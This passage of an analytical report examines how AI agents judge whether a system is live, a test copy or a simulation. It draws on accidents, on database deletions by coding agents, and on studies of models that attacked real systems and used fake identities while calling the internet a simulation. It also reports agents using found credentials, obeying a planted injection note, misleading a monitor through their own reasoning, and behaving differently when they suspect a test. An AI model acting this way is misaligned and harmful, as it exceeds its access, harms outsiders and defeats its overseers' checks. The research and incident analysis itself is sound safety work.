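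- allow them only under reduced-risk conditions, such as lower speed or force;
- prevent anyone from starting a dangerous movement by triggering a sensor.

If a machine cannot meet all four conditions, the selector has to activate other measures that make the working area safe.

The same action that removes one of the machine's protections adds others. The bypasses at Bayer and Formosa added none. At Bayer, bypassing the temperature interlock did not limit how much methomyl an operator could feed into a cold vessel. At Formosa, the hose opened the valve as easily during a normal reaction as in an emergency. A better design might have released the hose only when another reactor was empty and connected to receive the contents.

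Codex's normal setting makes this kind of exchange, with the sandbox's limits compensating for the missing approval prompts. Full access removes both the sandbox's limits and the prompts. A machine designer would expect a new restriction in return, such as confining Codex to a disposable copy of the project.

On a robot, changing the mode and starting work are also separate steps, but in Claude Code, approving a plan does both. OpenAI's desktop app is closer to the robot's selector, because enabling Full access only adds it as an option in a menu.

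The nearest equivalent to the hold-to-run switch is the "watch mode" that OpenAI included in its browser agent Operator in January 2025. On sensitive sites such as email, the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the page. This showed that the user was present, but not that they were paying attention. Tesla's steering-wheel sensor and a robot's hold-to-run switch have the same weakness, though the person holding the switch has a strong reason to watch the robot arm beside them.

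Slowing an agent down would limit some kinds of damage more than others. The Meta director whose agent deleted more than 200 emails might have saved most of them if the agent had deleted one every ten seconds. Slowing down an agent that can empty a database with a single command would make no difference, so the harness would have to limit how much each command can change.

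## How an agent tells a production system from a test copy

An AI agent has to infer whether a database is live from indirect signs, because no instrument can measure it. Aircraft designers faced a similar problem in deciding when an aircraft has landed, and the signs they chose were misleading at Warsaw in 1993.

### Lufthansa 2904

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. Two of the 70 people aboard died. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes how part of the braking equipment stayed locked for nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway.

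The locks prevented two of the braking devices from deploying in flight, which could cause a crash. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, and thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. The reversers would deploy only if weight had compressed both main landing gear legs, which took at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers would deploy only if the same condition was met or wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The pilots could not override either lock.

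Earlier arrivals had reported sudden changes in the wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, an annotated edition, explains that if the expected loss of airspeed never comes, the extra speed keeps the aircraft airborne for longer over the runway. The pilots had also banked to the right against a crosswind, and the right wheels touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The jolt gave the pilots the false impression that both sides were down, but the left landing gear did not compress until 1,525 metres. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, took hold about four seconds after that.

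The aircraft travelled 755 metres in those nine seconds. The investigators estimated that, at its average rate of braking, it would have needed about 310 metres more runway than it had. Earlier braking might have saved it, although brakes work poorly while the wings still carry much of the weight. The investigators mainly blamed the crew, who had landed fast and far along the runway with too strong a tailwind when they could still have climbed away. They also listed the braking locks as a factor.

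The sensors on the aircraft at Warsaw correctly showed that the left leg was carrying too little weight to compress, but the designers had taken this to mean the aircraft was still flying. Mars Polar Lander probably had the opposite problem, with its software recording a landing while the craft was still in the air. A lower weight limit would have released the spoilers sooner at Warsaw, but it would also have made an accidental release in flight more likely. Checks on an agent involve the same trade-off, because loosening them to allow harmless clean-ups also makes it more likely that the agent will delete live data.

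### What an agent has to go on

The A320's designers at least chose signs closely connected with landing, but an agent mostly relies on names, files and passwords that people created for other purposes.

The most obvious sign is the name of the server or database, which many teams label "production" for the live system or "staging" for the test copy. The name becomes misleading if someone later connects the test server to live data. Many commands also identify their target by a string of letters and digits instead of a name.

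Configuration files record which systems a project uses. A file can be out of date, or someone can replace it with a copy from another machine.

Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, show which systems the agent is allowed to enter. One token can open both the live system and the test copy, so the agent may wrongly conclude that it is in the right place when a server accepts its token.

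Many command-line tools act on whichever cluster of servers or cloud account someone last selected. The same command therefore does different things depending on the selection, much as the A320's knob did depending on the mode. An agent that does not check the selection has no reason to notice when the wrong cluster or account is selected.

A table full of real customers' orders suggests a live system but doesn't prove it, because teams often copy live data for testing. Live databases also contain disposable data. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a team whose agents twice deleted tables from production systems during debugging. Both were scratch tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so no harm was done. But the agents were running without approval prompts, and no control would have distinguished a scratch table from an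 important one.

### DataTalks.Club: the wrong list

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. That evening, the agent destroyed a different system, the DataTalks.Club course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work.

Both used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a list, called a state file, of everything it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes whatever is on the list. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, explains that he had added the new site to the course platform's Terraform setup to save $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate. The rest took about an hour:

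1. Grigorev had a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build it again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process partway.
2. He asked Claude to identify the duplicates with AWS's own tools and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the older one. Grigorev did not notice.
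4. Claude had trouble with the remaining duplicates and proposed `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created them. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

The older state file listed the live platform. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

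Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, but the missing file had only led to duplicates. If Claude had run the same command before unpacking the folder, it would presumably have deleted those duplicates and left the platform alone. The older file was accurate enough for Terraform to destroy the live platform, but Claude and Grigorev were mistaken about which file Terraform was using.

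Grigorev could have caught the mistake by reading the list of resources the command was about to delete. The command ran with an option that skips Terraform's confirmation prompt. He now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself. He has also moved the state file to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop.

Another of his safeguards shows why data can be a poor guide. Every night, an automatic process builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works. Anyone who looked only at the older rows could not distinguish this copy from the live database, which customers keep adding to.

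### PocketOS: a token that opened everything

The nine-second deletion mentioned earlier happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that two credentials did not match. Without asking, the agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

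The agent searched for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes, including live ones. The agent sent one command, which identified the volume only by a code, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. This deleted the production database and the backups that PocketOS could reach, which were in the same volume, so the company had to restore a copy that was three months old.

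When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. As with the Replit deletion, this explanation is weak evidence of what caused the action. If it is accurate, the agent knew its task was in staging but wrongly assumed its command would take effect only there, a mistake similar to that of the Formosa operator who probably thought he was at the reactor he had been cleaning. The setting *E* can therefore change from one command to the next, so a permission state chosen for "a staging session" covers only the commands whose effects stay in staging.

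Crane says the agent's instructions forbade destructive actions. But Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a warning in a prompt does not reduce an agent's ability to do damage.

Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control and that users had no way to restrict one. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single environment, but accepted that the process for creating a token did not make that choice obvious. The easiest way to create one had produced a token for the whole account.

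A narrower token might not have been enough. If PocketOS needed the token to manage the domains of its live service, one limited to production would still have given access to production. Abdelwahab describes tokens limited by account, workspace, project and environment, but mentions limits on specific actions only for third-party apps that a user has authorised. It would have been safer to keep any production token off the machine where an agent was working on staging.

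Railway recovered the data from its off-site backups and has since made deletions of this kind reversible for 48 hours. Railway (2026) said that people can tell a live system from a test copy even when the software interface doesn't distinguish them, and that agents lack this intuition. The interface was the bigger problem, because it would not have enforced the difference even for an agent with perfect intuition.

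### What decides the damage when an agent errs

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, November 2026) studies whether the damage depends mainly on the model, the restrictions around it or the database software. The researchers built an imaginary shop with a production and a staging area, and marked some production records so they could detect any loss.

The first part involved no AI. Scripts made 22 typical mistakes, where they applied, in four common databases (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite), with different permissions and with or without backups. Without backups, every committed deletion was permanent in all four. The minimum backup that each vendor recommends was enough to recover all the marked records.

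One of the mistakes was running a staging clean-up against production. None of the three protections tested prevented the loss: an account with only the permissions the vendor recommends for an application, a filter that blocked dangerous-looking commands, and both together. An application has to be able to delete rows, so a command that deletes the wrong ones looks ordinary.

In the second part, agents running on six small AI models carried out tasks in nine databases over 9,468 trials. One request read, "Staging is full of junk from last sprint's tests", and asked the agent to clean it up for the next day. Other tasks were to free disk space or repair a failing report. None of the prompts mentioned the danger.

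The share of trials with permanent loss under default settings ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% between the four main models and from 0% to about 15% between databases, so neither the model nor the database clearly mattered more. In over half of the trials with a loss, the agent had deleted only a backup copy of the orders table. The researchers therefore also counted the trials in which original records were lost, though they added this measure after seeing the first results:

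| Database | Default access | Vendor's recommended permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 48 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| MySQL | 31 of 432 | 29 of 432 |
| PostgreSQL | 21 of 432 | 21 of 432 |
| Cassandra | 0 of 432 | 1 of 432 |

The agents working on Cassandra were no more careful, and destroyed marked records in 62 of the 432 trials with default access. But Cassandra automatically saves a copy before it empties or deletes a table, and the researchers recovered everything from those copies.

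Valkey's losses came largely from agents confusing production with staging. A Valkey server holds several numbered databases, and every connection starts in number 0. The researchers had put production in number 0 and staging in number 1, and told the agents so. In 23 trials, an agent that was supposed to clear staging used the command that empties the current database without first switching to number 1. In another 15, the agent used a command that empties every database on the server. The recommended permissions blocked both commands.

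In PostgreSQL and MySQL, the recommended permissions did almost nothing to protect original records because they still allowed row deletions. Some agents that were refused permission to empty a table deleted its rows instead. The restrictions worked when they blocked the operation that did the damage. Valkey's result also depended partly on where the researchers had put the production data.

The models were small enough to run on a laptop, and the study did not include any leading model or commercial coding agent. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often Claude Code or Codex would make these mistakes. The first part applies more generally, because a database carries out a permitted deletion whichever model requests it.

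### Weighing the signs

Bayes' rule shows how an agent ought to combine several signs. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose that 5% of the databases an agent meets in clean-up tasks are live, so the odds that this one is live are 1 to 19. The database has the label "staging". If that label is half as common on live databases as on test copies, it halves the odds, and the probability that the database is live falls to 2.6%. The agent then finds that customers have written to the database within the last hour. If this is 20 times as common in live databases as in test copies, it multiplies the odds by 20:

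(1/19) × (1/2) × 20 = 10/19

Odds of 10 to 19 correspond to a probability of 10/29, or about 34%. The result depends heavily on how far the agent can trust the label:

| Effect of the "staging" label | Odds after both signs | Probability that the database is live |
|---|---|---|
| Divides the odds by 50 | 0.4 to 19 | 2% |
| Halves the odds | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| None, because the label is worthless | 20 to 19 | 51% |

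An agent that trusted the label would go ahead, but if the team had been careless with names, the agent would have about an even chance of deleting live data.

The calculation also assumes that the signs are independent. Suppose the agent finds "staging" in both the server's name and a configuration file and halves the odds twice, lowering the probability to 21%. If the same script wrote both labels, the second adds no information, and the probability should still be 34%.

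Even the most favourable row may not justify a deletion. If clearing a test copy saves $50 of work and losing the live database costs $500,000, the agent should proceed only when the odds that the database is live are below 1 to 10,000. If the odds start at 1 to 19, the evidence would have to cut them by a factor of more than 500, and a name or a configuration file is rarely that reliable.

### Separate credentials

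A team can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by giving the agent a credential that works only in staging. If the agent sends a command to production by mistake, the server rejects it, so *Ê* (in the earlier notation) can be wrong without harming production.

The restricted accounts that Kaya and colleagues tested limited what an agent could do but still let it change data in both production and staging, so the misdirected clean-up went through. An account with no rights in production would have stopped it, however the command was written, but they did not test one.

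A person still has to decide which systems are live, but someone who knows the systems can do this once, in advance. Salomon and colleagues, who work for a security company, recommend separate accounts for each environment, read-only access to production by default, and temporary extra rights when a task needs them. The team should then test, on every affected machine, that changes to production fail or require approval.

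Separation fails if the agent can find another credential, as an agent did at PocketOS. In an experiment, Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's password in a database table. Agents with restricted accounts found it in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly after the database had refused a command. In most of these cases, they were trying to make a change that the user had asked for but their own account did not allow. In a separate task, agents tried to log in under guessed administrator names in 127 of 288 trials, and the databases refused every attempt.

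Separate credentials also do not help an agent choose between targets inside production. The agents that deleted scratch tables were doing authorised work on live systems. At DataTalks.Club, one Terraform setup managed both the new site and the course platform, so a credential for that setup covered both. Separate setups in separate cloud accounts would have kept the platform out of the agent's reach. They would have cost about $5 to $10 a month, which Grigorev had hoped to save. He says he is considering separate accounts for development and production.

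### What separation costs

An agent without access to production may be unable to find out what is wrong there. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows Claude Code through eight database incidents in ten days at a large technology company whose system sends marketing messages. The agent could read all the code and run tests on a local database. In production, it could search only some of the logs, and it could not restart anything or open a session inside the database. It could write queries, but a person had to run them through a read-only connection.

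Five of the incidents happened because several processes were using the database at the same time, for example when two of them waited for the same row. Such a conflict can disappear in moments, often before a person has run the agent's query. In all five, the agent's first diagnosis was wrong or its first fix failed. In one, the team put three fixes into production before the problem was solved. Pinto judged that missing access was the only obstacle in one of the five, and that the other four also involved a reasoning error. In the remaining three incidents, the agent had everything it needed.

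This evidence comes from one company, and Pinto directed the agent himself. He did not compare it with an agent that had full access, so it is unclear from the study how many false starts better access would have prevented. A cheaper open-weight model handled about 79% of the requests, and a stronger model might have reasoned better from the same information.

The same arrangement also shows the benefit of separation. The agent ran in Claude Code's bypass mode, without permission prompts, and made about 3,000 tool calls, but it could not change the production database directly because its only access was read-only and went through a person. Its code changes also needed a second developer's approval.

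The agent mainly lacked information, which a team can provide without letting it change anything. Pinto proposes a safe way for agents to query production directly, an automatic record of database conflicts and a system for replaying them elsewhere. He also proposes a clear indication of which environment the agent is connected to, since someone had to switch between clusters by hand.

Reading live data is also risky because the data may contain instructions. Kaya and colleagues planted a customer-support note telling AI assistants to delete all cancelled orders. In PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and ClickHouse, agents that read the note obeyed it in 35 to 48% of trials. A read-only account would have blocked the deletions, but it would not stop an agent from obeying a note to send customers' details elsewhere.

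## When an agent takes the real world for a simulation

An agent can confuse two systems, as when it deletes production data instead of staging data, or it can mistake the real world for a simulation. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents had attacked real companies and people during security exercises. In several cases, the agents described the internet around them as a simulation in their written reasoning.

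### Four incidents at Anthropic

All four incidents at Anthropic happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where an agent must break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that each model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not list the systems in scope. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours, without the filters that stop Anthropic's released models from helping with cyberattacks.

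| Model | What its reasoning said about the setting | What it did outside the exercise | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was a simulation | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a company's database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | The internet was a replica, and nearby machines belonged to other contestants | Broke into an outside system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
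| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The company was real but part of the exercise | Downloaded and changed users' data | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | Took control of an outside system and read personal information | The model used up its token budget |

The people running the exercises made the first mistake. A model with its safeguards off and orders to attack belongs on a sealed network, so on the open internet *E* was outside *D(M)*. They did not know the models could reach the internet, and told them there was no access. At first, then, a model that treated everything it reached as part of the exercise was acting on what it had been told. But Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and continued for about 1,850 more.

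Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 session records in July, and the fourth in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as severe. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from replaying a few sessions.

### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Mythos 5 planned to publish a software package that it expected its target to install. When it tried to register with the public index for such packages, it ran into bot protection, and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing there would be unacceptable if the index were real, but decided it was fairly confident that the internet was a simulation, and carried on.

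Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise evidence that the systems were real. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the tool results Mythos 5 had received, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly called the evidence real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It had treated the results as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and ignored the question of whether they were real in 27%.

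This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model could skip it. They also had not been told that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a good reason to doubt any single sign that the setting was real.

That reason should have weakened as the signs accumulated. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the instruction put the odds of a real internet at 1 to 1,000, and that each new sign was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and make them about even. Mythos 5 met far more than ten signs. They would be no evidence of a real internet only if the simulation were good enough to produce all of them. For that, someone would have had to copy working payment services, e-mail providers and security companies for a single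 exercise, which was very unlikely from the start.

The researchers also paused the session at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to the plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to almost nothing by about action 1,400, when the model published the package. After a later context compaction, the share jumped to about 40%. No new evidence explains the jump, which suggests that the model's denials depended partly on the long conversation that had built up before the compaction.

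### Changing what the model saw

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the model's stated belief controlled its actions by editing what it had just seen at particular points in the record and letting it continue from there. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the tool results.

One set of replays began just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The model said the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in 88% when signs of reality, such as genuine certificate details, were added. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays whether or not these signs were added. In one, it wrote that it was looking at either the real index or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

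An unambiguous statement had much more effect. When the researchers put a line at the top of a tool result saying that the machine was live on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued with its original approach, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

In another experiment, a message from the user reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when it had worked for one turn since the reminder, in 45% after two turns and in 40% after three.

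In the replays, the user's instruction had lost more than half its effect after three turns, even though context compaction had not removed it from the conversation. A user who types "stay inside the test network" during a long session cannot count on the model to follow it an hour later. The result is weaker evidence about instructions given at the start, because the replays began in sessions where the model was already acting out of scope. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already begun it.

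### One model that checked and one that knew

The research model was about as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. The model then spent roughly 50,000 tokens (small units of text) on tests and deliberation to find out where it was. The security certificates were genuine, but a few replies came back implausibly fast and a well-known public storage site seemed to be missing. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

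A separate copy of the model judged that 66% of this evidence pointed to the real internet, while the original had judged that only 31% did. In replays, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Checking the setting is therefore not enough if the agent doing the checking needs a particular answer to finish its task.

The research model later stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. That may have been luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point. With a fictitious company's name, it never stopped. The researchers also wrote the first words of its reasoning for it. It always stopped when they wrote that the company was real, never when they wrote that the internet was a simulation, and 14% of the time when they wrote something neutral. For this model, at least, what it wrote about its setting strongly affected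 what it did. It was also willing to abandon the task when a later experiment offered it a way to do so.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After more than 1,800 actions without finding the flag, it looked for other systems belonging to the fictional company in its exercise and found a real company with almost the same name. When researchers asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it was authorised to enter the system. It cited the matching name and its ability to reach the site from the exercise network. Agents make much the same inference when they take an accepted password as proof that they are in the right place.

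More evidence that the system was real did not correct this mistake. When a registration record showed that the business was years old, Opus 4.7 still touched the company's system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read from the system. A note from the operator prohibiting access ended all contact. A label such as "production" may therefore have little effect on an agent that already knows the system is live, so the label should also specify who may change the system.

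The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but another configuration error stopped the command from working, so it looked for other ways to continue. It never called the environment a simulation in its reasoning, but in 87% of that reasoning it treated the outside machines as part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

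### Mistaken belief or biased reasoning

In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have attacked real systems that they believed were simulated. News reports repeated this explanation. Axios wrote in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that Mythos 5 had published its package "believing it was part of a simulation". Anthropic withdrew the explanation in September. It now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards calling the internet a simulation, and it regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

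The first reading has some support. The instructions were false, and parts of the exercise were simulated. People who are sure where they are also explain away contrary signs, as the operator at Formosa Plastics apparently did when he mistook a working interlock for a stuck valve. Mythos 5 also abandoned its route when it read an explicit statement in a tool result that the internet was real. That statement should have had no effect if the model had been wholly indifferent to whether it was acting in the real world or a simulation.

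But the errors all favoured continuing, and the model's answers changed with factors irrelevant to the truth. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. When it conceded a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and declared the environment certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 2% or less when asked to justify continuing, although it had received no new information.

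The model's statements cannot show whether it was honestly mistaken, because a model whose training had favoured whatever conclusion let it finish the task would also write "this is a simulation". Questioning the model later has the same weakness as the Replit agent's confession, and the answers also vary with the wording of the question. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of 234 actions where the reasoning mentioned a simulation, the tool's description indicated a real system. This is at most a hint, because the tool's descriptions sometimes include made-up details.

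A better test is to change the evidence and watch how the model acts. This test suggests that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased, because a model that was merely mistaken should have slowed down once it admitted that the target might be real. Mythos 5 may still have believed its conclusion. People can sincerely talk themselves into a convenient conclusion, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But sincerity would not excuse its actions, because a 5% chance of attacking a stranger's system is a reason to stop. Honest error explains more of the research model's conduct, since it ran tests and largely acted on what it concluded, though its reading of the tests was also biased.

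Anthropic examined Mythos 5's training and found no single cause of the bias. Many training tasks take place on imitation websites. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act, such as using a colleague's payment card, by reasoning (correctly) that the setting was not real. Anthropic had also developed some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot proceed. It left them out of the final version because it feared they made the model lazy and because its employees preferred the version without them. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

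### The British incident

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

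The agents were not told to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that no solution existed within the rules, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. In August, UK AISI said it could not be certain what the agent had understood about the people it was targeting.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), one of two further studies that appeared on 23 October, reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

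The other came from UK AISI's own researchers. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst case with simulated tool results, starting from the compaction summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. The original summary had called real people "personas", so they first made its wording neutral. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.

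When given about four clarifications and asked separately, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared to do so in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25.

Anthropic had found that one plain statement was enough to make Mythos 5 change course. The results may differ partly because of where the information appeared. Anthropic's statement was in the latest tool result, while the British clarifications were inside a long summary, and the reminder experiment had already shown how quickly an instruction loses its effect. The two tests also replayed different attacks, at different stages.

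Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people, and only Opus 5.5 did not. The size of the gap depended on the question: when the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep one. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, but that was the correct year. The researchers found no clearly invalid argument for thinking the maintainer was real.

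METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and UK AISI is also giving it the British transcripts. METR had apparently published no findings on either by early December 2026.

### How a wrong guess reaches summaries and monitors

The word "personas" in the compaction summary shows how an agent's mistake about its setting can persist after the reasoning that led to it is gone. A summary often records the agent's conclusion about where it is without the doubts or evidence behind it. When the agent resumes its work, that conclusion looks like an established fact.

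The same conclusion can mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 session through a monitor that reviews agents' work afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning misled it into treating the session as if nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

This is good evidence for withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Anthropic estimates that the classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The research model's attack looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. Like the agent, the classifier had to infer whether the setting was real or simulated, and withholding the agent's reasoning did not help it do so correctly.

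### Suspecting a test

An agent that suspects it is in a simulation is often right, since developers do much of their training and testing of agents in simulations. But the suspicion can distort test results. An agent that thinks its surroundings are fake may decide that harmful actions do not matter, and so look more dangerous than it would be among systems it took to be real. If it thinks someone is testing its conduct, it may instead behave better than usual and look safer.

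Järviniemi and colleagues met both problems when they gave eight models 100 simulated security exercises with an opportunity to attack outsiders:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
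| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when an attack looked impractical. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

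The low figures for the newer Claude models have the opposite weakness. While working, these models raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of their conduct, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The figures may be low because the models improved or because they recognised what the researchers were looking for. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

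The rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In Anthropic's own simulated version, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic counted more kinds of harmful action, and the AI model that ran the simulation tried to provoke them. In every harmful run, the tested model had said that the environment or the people in it were fake.

These tests were simulations, as the model said, so they cannot show what a model would do if it mistook a real setting for one. The incidents provide that evidence, because Mythos 5 said real systems were simulated and attacked them. Models also suspect simulations in ordinary work, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% of its internal traffic. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

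Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them that it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". It is difficult to measure whether they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports Anthropic's finding that internal signs of suspecting a test were linked to a substantive choice in 43% of audit sessions with Mythos 5.2, up from 32% with Opus 5. The post objects that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed. If suspicion made the model more careful, the audits overstate its safety, and if it made the model more reckless, they understate it.

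## What to do when the setting is unknown

An agent that cannot tell whether a system is live, or even real, still has to decide what to do. The standard answer in computer security is the principle of "fail-safe defaults," which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it.

Designers of any large system overlook some cases, so it is safer to list what the system allows than what it forbids. The system then refuses a request that nobody thought about, and the person who made it soon complains. With a list of what is forbidden, the system would let the same request through, and perhaps nobody would notice.

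Refusal is safe when it leaves everything as it was, which is usually true when an agent declines to read a file. It is less safe when the current state may already be doing harm, as with a car in traffic or an agent halfway through changing a database.

### Cruise: a car that moved

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

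Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software chose between staying put and pulling out of traffic. The choice depended on what the car had hit, on which side and how hard. Cruise (2024) later released an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which traced the movement to two errors:

- The software placed the pedestrian at the side of the car. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car had to stop in the outermost lane.
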